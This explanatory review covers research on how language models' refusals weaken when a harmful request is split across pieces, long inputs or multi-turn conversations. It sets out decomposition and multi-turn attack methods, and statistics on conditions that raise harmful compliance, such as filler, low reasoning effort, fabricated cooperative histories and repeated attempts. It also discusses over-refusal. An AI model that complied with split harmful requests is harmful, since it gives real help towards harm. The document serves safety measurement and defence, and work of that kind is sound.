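# How refusal weakens when a harmful request is spread across several pieces of input

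## What counts as spreading a harmful request across pieces, and how is refusal measured?

Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests, such as help with fraud or instructions for a weapon. A model that refuses a harmful request stated in one plain sentence will often comply when the same goal is spread across several documents, conversation turns, images or tool results. The size of the measured difference depends a good deal on how a study defines both spreading a request and refusing it.

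### How training produces refusal

A model first learns language in general, then learns to refuse, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model requests paired with the answers it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For years, the grade on a safety-related request depended mainly on whether the model had correctly refused or complied.

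Refusal training ties a model's decision to the intent that a request's wording suggests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way. Given two requests for the same technical information, o3 fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded malicious.

Their alternative, safe completion, which OpenAI built into GPT-5 in August 2025, grades the answer instead of the request. Fine-tuning teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

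reward = helpfulness × safety

In a hypothetical example, a detailed harmful answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0.9 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal that is perfectly safe but nearly useless might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous detail might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training pushes the model towards that answer.

On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT use, GPT-5's reasoning model gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points where intent was unclear and 10 where it was malicious. Those two models differ in many ways besides safety training. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in safety training, safety improved where intent was unclear and stayed about the same on malicious prompts.

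A safe completion declines part of a request and answers the rest, which makes refusals harder to count. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public description of how its models should behave, named "refusal or safe completion" as the responses to harmful instructions. In its safety documentation for the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly measures the share of answers free of disallowed content, whether or not the model refused.

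### What makes a request split

In a split request, no single piece states the goal, but the pieces together imply it. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, define this with two conditions on a harmful request *h* and pieces *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. Local incompleteness means that no *f*ᵢ states *h*, and global sufficiency means that some way of combining the pieces, *C*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ), yields a goal equivalent to *h*. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems that monitor messages. Harm is direct if one message realises a harmful intent by itself, and contextual if only a set of messages does.

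*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example in which someone splits a robotics project into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions need not mention a robot, so the first condition is easy to meet. The second is less certain, because an electric bicycle also has batteries, motors and sensors. The questions point to a robot only if they include more specific details, such as a sensor that has to tell dark tape from a pale floor. Sufficiency is a matter of degree, and a study has to check it. Fu and colleagues had an independent judge model test both conditions, and nearly all of their items passed.

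A piece can also meet the first condition and still look suspicious. A model that refuses such a piece may have reacted to one alarming word without inferring the goal.

### One context or many sessions

The term "decomposition attack" covers two situations that should be treated separately. In the first, all the pieces are in one context, meaning the text and other input that the model can read when it answers. For example, a builder who pastes all three robotics questions into one message gives the model all the information needed to identify the robot. In the second, the builder asks each question in a separate chat and combines the answers outside the model. Liao and colleagues study this many-session case, in which no single chat contains the goal.

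Compliance means something different in each case. If the model sees the whole goal and still gives full harmful help, refusal has failed. If it sees only a question about motor torque, it is right to answer, and any failure lies in the surrounding system, which might have linked the chats. A single conversation moves from the second case to the first. The model has one piece at the first turn, but by the last it has all of them, along with its own earlier answers, so a refusal then comes after it has already given most of the help.

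A model combines pieces within one context through attention. As it produces each token (a word or part of a word), it draws information from earlier tokens, and attention weights set how much each contributes. A passage with a very small weight has little direct influence on that token.

Internal activations are the numbers a model computes, layer by layer, between its input and its output. Researchers can search them for signs that the model represents a request as harmful, or change them and see whether refusal changes.

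A guard model is a separate classifier that labels inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, such models were developed for settings where one message contains the whole harm, which a split request avoids. Developers now add other checks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes scans of certain conversations, automated searches for unsafe patterns across conversations, and classifiers that read the model's activations as it generates text.

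### What else changes when a request is split

Splitting a request usually changes more than the number of pieces. For example, spreading a 20-word robotics request over eight 500-word articles, each with one relevant 20-word sentence, would also increase the total input to 4,000 words and the relevant text to 160 words.

| Quantity | One sentence | Eight articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces | 1 | 8 |
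| Total length | 20 words | 4,000 words |
| Share of the input that carries the goal | 100% | 4% |
| Inference needed to join the pieces | none | eight facts to connect |
| Replies the model has already given | 0 | 0, or 7 if each article gets its own turn |
| Attempts | 1 | often several, if the experimenter tries different splits |

For a harmful request, the third row is the harmful share of the input. Several of these quantities affect refusal even when the request is not split. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added padding to harmful tasks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) without splitting the tasks. With 200,000 tokens of random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to half its starting level according to the results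 section. At that length, Grok 4 Fast also failed harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate does not indicate that it gave more harmful help.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model complies. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for mildly contentious verdicts on institutions. When one harmless question was asked and answered first, compliance fell in all nine, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, found that eight models complied with 75.3% of ambiguous cybersecurity requests when asked directly, 57.8% after fabricated replies in which the assistant had refused, and 81.0% after fabricated acceptances. They also led models through a task step by step while keeping the original request in the dialogue, and compliance fell from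 74.2% to 57.2%. Extra turns can therefore make a model more cautious, so a study that delivers its pieces over a conversation measures the effect of those turns together with the effect of splitting.

The number of attempts also affects measured success rates, but it is easier to overlook. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries per request and the other had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Without any attack method, they succeeded on 83% of 160 prompts with Llama 2 7B Chat by trying each prompt up to 50 times.

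Asking the pieces as separate questions also makes at least one refusal more likely, because the model can refuse each question. If a model declines each of five pieces with probability 10%, independently, it declines at least one of them 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵) and all five almost never. A study has to state whether it counts the request as refused when the model declines any piece or only when it declines all of them.

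A curve of refusal against number of pieces therefore means little unless the experimenter holds the other factors fixed. If each new piece comes with its own article, the added length alone could explain the whole slope. The experimenter can keep length constant by trimming filler as pieces are added, keep the harmful share constant by fixing the amount of goal text, and control the factors in the last two rows by using a single message and a single attempt. Inference is harder to hold fixed because it can change with the number of pieces. In Fu and colleagues' benchmark, two pieces simply add up, three form a chain, and four require the model to supply a missing link, so the inference gets harder as pieces are added. Two controls help with this. One places the explicit request in the same filler, and the other splits a harmless goal in the same way to test whether the model can join the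 pieces.

Requests with the same number of translated components can still differ in how much text is translated. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated only one component of each harmful request, either the instruction or the harmful content. In Chinese, the instructions averaged 5.3 characters and the harmful content 14.3, so their comparison varied the amount of translated text as well as the component.

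### Four measures that can disagree

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The harmful compliance rate, which papers often call attack success rate, is the share for which the model gives the harmful help, as determined by a judge that is usually another language model. Fu and colleagues report a safety ratio, the share of answers that their judge scores below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how far they serve the harmful goal. Failed and partial answers therefore count as safe. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. Measuring it requires a second set of prompts, such as XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts superficially resemble unsafe ones.

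Take an invented set of 100 answers, 80 to harmful requests and 20 to harmless ones.

| Answer | Number | Refusal? | Harmful help? | Safe under the safety ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request: flat refusal | 32 | yes | no | yes |
| Harmful request: safe completion | 12 | depends on the rule | no | yes |
| Harmful request: willing but useless answer | 16 | no | no | yes |
| Harmful request: partial harmful help | 8 | no | yes, in part | yes |
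| Harmful request: full harmful help | 12 | no | yes | no |
| Harmless request: refusal | 5 | yes (over-refusal) | no | not scored |
| Harmless request: normal answer | 15 | no | no | not scored |

For one model on one day, the refusal rate is 32 out of 80, or 40%, and rises to 55% if safe completions count as refusals. The harmful compliance rate is 25%, or 15% if only full help counts as compliance. The safety ratio is 85%, and the over-refusal rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

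Suppose splitting the requests confuses the model, and 20 of the flat refusals become willing but useless answers. The refusal rate drops from 40% to 15%, while harmful compliance and the safety ratio don't change. If the eight partial answers become full ones instead, the safety ratio falls to 75% and the refusal rate stays at 40%.

Published results show similar gaps. In one of Zhou and colleagues' conditions, the model refused 84.7% of requests and gave unsafe help on 11.6%, which add up to less than 100%. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sorted answers to biology research prompts on a five-step scale from full compliance to no response. Across 19 models, the refusal rate for the same answers was 30.2% under a strict rule and 47.3% under a lenient one that also counted hedged, partial help as refusal. Yang and colleagues add an outcome for cases in which the provider's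 filter, rather than the model, blocks the request and the user gets no answer.

### Who decides what an answer was

Older studies often found refusals by searching for stock phrases. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) points out that this fails on newer models because Qwen 3, for example, opens its reasoning with the same word whether or not it then refuses. Phrase matching also overcounts refusals because harmless answers can carry disclaimers, and small judge models undercount them when a refusal comes with partial help, as *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three human annotators also disagreed on roughly 11% of responses, mostly ones that offered partial help.

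Judges tend to agree more on whether a model refused than on whether its answer was harmful, so the measure closer to actual harm often seems less dependable. When Zhou and colleagues swapped judges in a pilot, one model's unsafe rate rose from 6.4% to 17.4%, although the two judges gave the same refusal label to 97.9% of its answers. In their main experiment, the judges also agreed on about 98% of unsafe labels, so how much judges disagree about harm seems to depend on the answers. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared three additional judges with its main ones and found 94% to 95% agreement on refusal and 85% to 91% on harmful compliance.

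Judge error does most damage when it differs between the conditions under comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

where *α* is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose that *α* is 10% for both explicit and split requests and that the judge catches 90% of real successes in each. With explicit requests it miscounts 5% of failures, and the measured rate is 13.5%. If the answers to split requests are vaguer and it miscounts 20% of those failures, the measured rate is 27%. Harmful compliance then appears to double although nothing about the model's safety has changed, so a study comparing the two needs the judge's error rates for each.

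## Do models refuse less when the pieces lie in one long input?

In February 2026, Fu and colleagues reported tests in which 15 models received all the pieces of a request in one input. The models almost never fully helped with an explicit request. When the same requests were split, the models fully helped with nearly half of them in short inputs and more than half in long ones. The explicit and split versions also differ in what they contain, so it is less clear how much of that gap comes from the splitting.

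### The benchmark and its averages

Fu and colleagues took the first 100 entries from AdvBench, a public 2023 list of 520 harmful requests. Each request appears in four forms: word for word as a single piece, or rewritten by a language model as two, three or four pieces. The pieces either stand alone or are placed at random positions in books from a public collection, which bring the input to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. With 100 requests, four forms and three lengths, each model receives 1,200 inputs, all ending with the same neutral instruction to combine the information.

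A judge model then scored each answer against the original request to give the safety ratio. Two other judge models gave the same scores in 96% to 97% of cases. The judges did not have to read the long text, so its length could not confuse them.

| Pieces | How the pieces combine | Average safety ratio, no filler | Average safety ratio, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the request is explicit | 100% | 95% |
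| 2 | they add up | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | each depends on the one before | 54% | 41% |
| 4 | the model must supply a missing link | 52% | 40% |

Most of the drop in refusal comes at the first split. Without filler, going from one piece to two lowers refusal by 40 points, and going from two to four lowers it by another 8. At 64,000 tokens, the same steps lower it by 50 points and 5 points.

The cause of the small decline after two pieces is unclear because the type of inference changes along with the number of pieces, and Fu and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute it to the depth of reasoning. The decline also did not appear consistently when they repeated the test on 100 requests from HarmBench, a second public collection, with GPT-oss-20b and GPT-oss-120b, two open-weight OpenAI models. Without filler, GPT-oss-120b scored 97% on explicit requests and 92%, 94% and 96% on requests split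 into two, three and four pieces. At 64,000 tokens, it scored 91% on explicit requests and 69%, 71% and 68% on split ones. Scores were lower for split requests than for explicit ones, at least in long inputs, but did not fall steadily as the number of pieces increased.

The gap does not depend much on which requests are in the benchmark. Fu and colleagues redrew the set of 100 requests 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference between the explicit and split averages each time. Without filler, the difference was 44 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 48. At both longer lengths it was 53 points, with an interval from 49 to 56. The same 15 models were used throughout, so these intervals don't measure how much the gap would vary with a different set of models. The gap also persisted when three of the models were tested on all 520 requests. When another language model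 wrote the pieces, GPT-oss-20b's safety ratios changed by 3.4 points on average and still declined with length.

### Large differences between models

Few of the individual models scored close to the averages. Without filler, GPT-oss-120b kept a safety ratio of 90% to 93% on split requests, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to between 7% and 9%. Two of OpenAI's closed models also differed widely, with GPT-4.1 averaging 20% across all the split conditions and lengths and the newer GPT-5.2 averaging 78%. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score quite differently.

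Some of the spread may come from outside the models. Fu and colleagues reached all of them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other companies' servers. Hadeliya and colleagues, who used it for most of their models, warn that these companies may add their own safety filters.

The effect of filler is just as uneven. The published averages cover all 15 models, but the two GPT-oss models also have separate figures. Multiplying the overall average by 15, subtracting the two GPT-oss scores and dividing by 13 gives the average for the other 13 models.

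| Average safety ratio on split requests | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 89% | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| The other 13 models | 50% | 40% | 42% |
| All 15 models | 56% | 43% | 42% |

The two GPT-oss models scored lower on safety each time the input grew. The other 13 models lost about 10 points with the first 16,000 tokens, then gained 1 or 2 on average as the input grew to 64,000, so at least some of them became safer as more filler was added after the initial drop. GPT-5.2 did not get worse beyond 16,000 tokens. Its lowest score on split requests, 67%, came with four pieces at that length.

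Such a rise does not necessarily mean better judgement, because a model that loses track of the pieces in a long text also scores as safe. Hadeliya and colleagues, whose padding tests produced similar rises, argue that a refusal rate is hard to interpret without a way to identify what triggered the refusals.

The GPT-oss results also show that a model can do well on ordinary safety tests and still help with harmful requests split across a long input. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models on five standard prompt sets, including AdvBench, and both GPT-oss models ranked among the three safest. Both were also safe on split requests when the input was short, but at 64,000 tokens they gave full harmful help with more than half of these requests.

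### Where the pieces lie and what surrounds them

Language models often have more trouble finding information in the middle of a long text than at either end. If the same weakness affected refusal, the safety ratio should depend on where the pieces are. Fu and colleagues placed them in four regions of the input and found little change in the ratio for GPT-oss-120b.

The safety ratio changed with the distance between the pieces, which were either all next to each other, all within a quarter of the text, or spread over the whole text. The table gives the ratios averaged over two, three and four pieces.

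| Model and arrangement | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b, next to each other | 92% | 87% | 79% |
| GPT-oss-120b, within a quarter of the text | 79% | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-oss-120b, over the whole text | 77% | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-oss-20b, next to each other | 79% | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-oss-20b, within a quarter of the text | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| GPT-oss-20b, over the whole text | 76% | 75% | 67% |

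GPT-oss-120b's safety seems to depend on whether anything separates the pieces, and much less on how far apart they are. Separating them within a quarter of a 1,000-token text, or 250 tokens, lowered its safety by 13 points, and spreading them over the whole text lowered it hardly any further. GPT-oss-20b was about equally safe in all three arrangements, so the effect differs even between two models from the same family.

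The subject of the filler also matters. When Fu and colleagues replaced the unrelated books with background text on the topic of the request, the safety ratio rose from 69% to 80% at 4,000 tokens and by 32 points at 64,000 tokens. The two kinds of filler were equally long, so length alone does not determine the result. Fu and colleagues suggest that related text makes the combined goal more coherent and easier to recognise, while unrelated text hides it. A simpler possibility is that text about a harmful subject contains warning signs of its own, which a model can react to without joining any pieces.

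### Can the models put the pieces together?

A model can hardly refuse a harmful goal that it hasn't worked out from the pieces. To test whether models could work out the combined goal, Fu and colleagues wrote harmless counterparts to the requests, split them in the same way and checked whether the model recovered the goal. The results for GPT-oss-20b are below, with its safety ratios on the harmful versions.

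| Pieces | Harmless goal recovered (0 / 16,000 / 64,000 tokens) | Safety ratio on harmful version (0 / 16,000 / 64,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% / 90% / 75% | 100% / 100% / 99% |
| 2 | 100% / 100% / 95% | 91% / 65% / 53% |
| 3 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 90% / 76% / 51% |
| 4 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 86% / 59% / 40% |

With four pieces in 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b recovered the harmless goal every time and gave full help with 60% of the harmful requests. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that the models can find and join harmless pieces, but weaker evidence about what they do with harmful ones, since a model could join the harmless pieces and merely list the harmful ones. Fu and colleagues concede that the result does not show how the models process each harmful goal. The accuracies on harmless goals also come in steps of five percentage points,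 which suggests a fairly small set of harmless items.

The top row of the table raises a problem for the main comparison. GPT-oss-20b failed in a quarter of cases when a single harmless request was hidden in 64,000 tokens, although it had almost no trouble with the split versions. One sentence may be easier to overlook than several related ones. If the model overlooks explicit harmful requests at a similar rate, it gives no harmful answer to them and scores as safe, so its 99% on explicit requests at that length may include many that it never noticed. The near-perfect explicit scores in long inputs would then overstate how often the models refuse, and so exaggerate the gap between explicit and split requests.

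### More reasoning, more safety training, or a reminder

Users can set how much the GPT-oss models reason before answering. On split requests without filler, GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio was 72% at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. At 64,000 tokens, the ratios were 12%, 40% and 63%. The medium figures match the model's scores in the main test, which used default settings. A different default would have moved this model far up or down the ranking, so some of the spread between the 15 models may reflect how much each reasons by default.

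The written reasoning gives some idea of what the extra effort does. Fu and colleagues sorted GPT-oss-20b's reasoning on split requests at 16,000 tokens into safe outcomes and two kinds of failure.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Failed to recognise the harm | Gave a warning and complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
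| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low reasoning effort, models typically failed by assembling the pieces and treating the result as an ordinary task. This became much rarer with more reasoning. Cases where models complied but gave a warning fell less steeply, so their share of failures grew from 22% at low effort to more than 40% at medium and high effort. It seems that longer reasoning mostly helps models notice the harm and does less to stop them from complying once they have noticed it.

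Extra reasoning effort improved safety most on requests that needed harder inference. Fu and colleagues suggest that working out the goal and judging it may compete for a limited amount of reasoning. The traces fit that idea but cannot prove it, because more effort also changes other things about an answer, including its style and the chance that the model corrects itself. The gains shrank as effort increased. Averaged over input lengths, the safety ratio rose from 27% at low effort to 65% at medium and 80% at high, and going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

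They also tested safety training meant for reasoning models by comparing a small open model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions of it that other researchers had made safer. SafePATH trains the model to start its reasoning safely, and STAR-1 trains it on about 1,000 safety examples. In a separate test, they gave three larger models a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's input) with a reminder to consider whether the combined information could do harm.

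| Change | Model | Safety ratio on split requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePATH training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34% → 82% | 1.6% → 41.2% |
| STAR-1 training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34% → 55% | 1.6% → 36.4% |
| Reminder | GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| Reminder | GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| Reminder | GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

Both trained versions reached 100% on explicit requests, up from 72% for the original model. On split requests, STAR-1 still gave full harmful help 45% of the time. Both versions also refused far more harmless prompts. Of the 250 in XSTest, the original model refused 4, SafePATH 103 and STAR-1 91. A model that refuses that many harmless prompts will also refuse more harmful ones, even if it is no better at telling them apart, so the gains on split requests probably overstate any improvement in judgement.

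Oddly, the original model's safety ratio was higher with four pieces (47.5%) than with two (29%), perhaps because a model of that size often failed to join four pieces. If so, the ratio counted some of those failures as safe responses.

The reminder worked better and caused less over-refusal, although its over-refusal figures come from a different set of 100 sensitive but harmless questions and aren't directly comparable with those from XSTest. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, is the most informative case. One added instruction raised its safety ratio by 56 points while its over-refusal fell slightly. It could therefore often tell that the combined goal was harmful, but had not checked without the instruction. In a project summary on SoS-VO, a website for security research, the team calls this an "activation gap", meaning that the models can judge the goal but fail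 to do so. This doesn't cover every failure, because 24% of GPT-4.1's answers were still fully harmful with the instruction.

### What the comparison with explicit requests leaves open

The judge model that checked the 300 splits found a warning sign in at least one piece of 161 of them (54%), so the pieces are less neutral than the definition of a split request might suggest. The share was about the same for splits into two, three and four pieces.

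This makes the refusals hard to interpret. A model that refused whenever a piece looked suspicious and otherwise complied, without ever working out a goal, would have a safety ratio of about 54%, close to the 56% that the 15 models averaged without filler. Few of the models can have worked exactly like that. GPT-oss-120b was safe far more often than the warning signs alone would explain, and Gemini 2.5 Flash must have complied with most of the splits that contained a warning sign. But the average alone is not evidence that models recognise combined goals about half the time. Separate safety ratios for splits with and without a warning sign would help to distinguish recognising a combined goal from reacting to a suspicious piece.

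A bigger problem is that the explicit version contains a request, while the split versions contain statements of fact that together answer it. To comply with the explicit version, the model has to supply the harmful information from its own knowledge, but it can comply with the split versions by arranging what the user has already given it. In a harmless version of the test, the explicit input would contain a sentence asking how to build a line-following robot, and the split input would contain paragraphs from a building guide. A model might treat the question and the guide differently even if the guide came in one piece.

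| | In one place | In several pieces |
|---|---|---|
| A request for the information | 100% | not tested |
| Material that answers the request | not tested | 60%, 54% and 52% |

Measuring the effect of splitting requires comparing two cells in the same row. The main result instead compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, which changes both the content and the number of pieces. The paper has no control, even in its additional experiments, that presents the same material as a single unsplit passage followed by the same instruction. Splitting would account for the whole first drop if models nearly always refused such a passage, but splitting it in two would have had no effect if they refused it about 60% of the time.

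There is some reason to expect a result well below 100%. Even without filler, when the pieces are next to each other in an input of a few sentences, the average falls from 100% to 60%.

Models also often process harmful passages that arrive in one piece. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages of about 311 tokens each and asked them to do nine ordinary tasks with the text, such as translating, summarising or explaining it. A moderation classifier labelled the answers. GPT-5.2 produced harmful text in 35.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.9%. When the task was to explain the passage, which is fairly close to what Fu and colleagues asked for, GPT-5.2 produced harmful text 41% of the time. It gave full harmful help on 22% of split requests.

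Those rates are not directly comparable. The passages in Chu and colleagues' study contain hate, harassment, sexual content, self-harm and violence, whereas AdvBench includes many requests about cybercrime and other illegal acts. Their classifier also flags harmful text anywhere in an answer, whether or not the answer fulfils a particular request. The study still shows that models that seldom comply with explicit harmful requests can comply fairly often when an ordinary task contains an unsplit harmful passage.

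The models also produced harmful text far more often when repeating the user's material than when writing their own, which supports the distinction between requests and material. Averaged over the nine models, the harmful rate was 51% for translation, which only passes on the user's text, and 7% for writing posts on the passage's topic, which draws mostly on the model's own knowledge. Refusal can't explain all of that difference, because writing on a topic also leaves more room for a harmless answer.

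The task also affects refusal, though not always in the same direction. Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, gave models unsplit harmful documents and found that Llama 2 refused to translate them more often than it refused to summarise them. Google's Gemini Pro summarised 28 of 100 such documents and translated 4. In Chu and colleagues' newer tests, however, translation was the task most likely to yield harmful text. The 2026 benchmark uses one fixed instruction, which makes its conditions comparable, but another instruction might well have given different levels of refusal.

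An OpenAI model that puts a user's own material in order could be following OpenAI's rules. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version allowed a model to transform restricted content that the user had supplied, including hazardous information, and prohibited this only for sexual content involving minors. The judge in Fu and colleagues' study compares the answer only with the original request, so it can give the same score to an answer that adds dangerous knowledge and to one that repeats what the user wrote.

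Two of Fu and colleagues' comparisons avoid the problem because they keep the material the same and change only its surroundings. Adding filler lowered the average safety ratio on split requests from 56% to 42%. Moving the pieces apart lowered GPT-oss-120b's ratio from 86% to 68% and barely changed GPT-oss-20b's. These drops of 14 and 18 points are substantial, but much smaller than the 40 to 50 point difference between one piece and two. The effect of filler may not depend on splitting. In the 2023 tests, Llama 2 refused more often when asked to summarise short harmful documents than long ones, and each of those documents was in one piece.

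## Do models refuse less when the pieces arrive over a conversation?

Two studies found that models give far more unsafe answers late in a conversation than at the start. One combines splitting the request with several other changes, and the other doesn't split the request at all, so neither isolates the effect of splitting.

### The same query at five lengths

In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 harmful queries, each with an image. They used three language models to turn each query into dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply. They then gave the single prompts and the 8,000 dialogues to 17 models that accept images, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers safe or unsafe. The first row below averages the rates they published for each of the 17 models.

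| Unsafe answers | Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 19% | 33% | 44% | 45% | 49% |
| Safest model at that length | 11% | 19% | 30% | 35% | 42% |
| Least safe model at that length | 41% | 47% | 54% | 51% | 57% |

About 25 of the 30 points were lost by the fourth turn, much as most of the drop in long inputs came with the first split. Every model was less safe at eight turns than with a single prompt, although five became slightly safer between four and six turns. The gap between the safest and least safe models shrank from 31 points to 15, so a good score on single prompts was much less useful for predicting how a model would do at the eighth turn.

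These models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier. Their inputs were at most 4,096 tokens long, so the rise occurred without the tens of thousands of tokens of filler used in the long-input tests.

### What else the dialogues changed

GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both sides of these dialogues, so the earlier replies were not the tested model's own. Zhu and colleagues also removed any refusals from the assistant's replies. The tested model therefore sees an assistant that has cooperated throughout, even where the tested model itself might have refused. Yang and colleagues' results with fabricated acceptances suggest that such a history raises compliance by itself. There is a smaller bias in the other direction, because the writing models sometimes mentioned their safety policies, which may have reminded the tested models to be careful.

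The dialogues also use four known techniques for getting around refusals, and the single prompts mostly don't. Some dialogues start on a harmless subject and reach the harmful one late, which delays the request but doesn't necessarily split it.

A further test on 14 open models compared single prompts with three kinds of four-turn dialogue. Averaged over the models, the dialogues produced unsafe answers 49%, 46% and 33% of the time, against 26% for single prompts. The 33% figure is for dialogues that came with an image of random noise, and three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to those dialogues than to single prompts. If the three kinds contain equally harmful queries, what a dialogue contains can change the rate of unsafe answers by 16 points while the number of turns stays the same.

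The choice of queries may also widen the gap. Zhu and colleagues drew on existing datasets for queries that three small models had blocked as single prompts. A model that refuses a query in one wording may well answer it in another, so changing the wording was likely to produce some rise in answers, whatever the number of turns.

An answer can also be labelled "unsafe" without giving harmful help. On health, finance and law, an answer counts as unsafe if it lacks a disclaimer that it isn't professional advice, and on politics if it expresses an opinion. All 17 models gave unsafe answers more than 65% of the time on financial advice. A model that drops its disclaimers as a chat goes on would look steadily less safe under this rule. Human labels on 150 answers per model matched the judge's labels 89% of the time overall, but the judge could still make more mistakes on long dialogues than on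 single prompts.

One detail fits poorly with the idea that caution simply wears off. The same query could get an unsafe answer at two turns, safe ones at four and six, and an unsafe one again at eight. Each length is a freshly written dialogue, so the particular wording must matter as well as the length. Zhu and colleagues penalise this inconsistency in a score they call the Safety Index:

Safety Index = (1 − weighted unsafe rate) × (1 − inconsistency)

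The index's weights shrink exponentially as dialogues get longer, so single prompts get roughly two thirds of the total weight and eight-turn dialogues get about 1% at most. That is an odd weighting for an index of safety in conversation, and the separate rates are more informative.

### A moderator that spells out the goal

As a defence, Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to infer the harmful query behind a dialogue and its image, and to identify the query's category. They then add the inferred query and a safety rule for that category to the answering model's system prompt.

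This moderator clearly reduced unsafe answers in the open models tested, except for two LLaVA-NeXT models, which improved only after extra training on following the moderator's instructions. It also did better than LlavaGuard, a guard model trained on single questions and answers. The result is consistent with that of the reminder in Fu and colleagues' long-input tests. But the moderator supplies a rule as well as the goal, so it is hard to tell which of the two the models were missing.

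The gains may overstate how much the moderator helps. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 7,000 of the 8,000 dialogues and tested it on the other 1,000. Each query appears in four dialogues, so a random split would put many of the same queries in both sets. The moderator also helped most on professional advice, where the rule requires a disclaimer and the judge checks for one.

The moderator's main side effect was more refusals, especially in the two Llama 3.2 models. Zhu and colleagues had hoped for safe answers instead and describe the extra refusals as overfitting. The test dialogues all came from harmful queries, so they can't show how often the moderator would make a model refuse a harmless question.

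### Fifty-one answers to a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis followed conversations much further in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026). They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

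A message's depth is its position in the conversation, counting the opening request as 0, so the model's answers have odd depths. Depth 11 is the model's sixth answer, and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

For the short conversations, they generated a complete tree. The model wrote two answers to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two replies to each answer, and so on. The number of messages doubles at every step, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 answers at depth 11. They generated ten trees for each model and request. A complete tree of depth 101 would be too large to generate, so for the long conversations they generated 2,500 single paths for each model and request.

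| Safe answers | First answer | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-oss-20b, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
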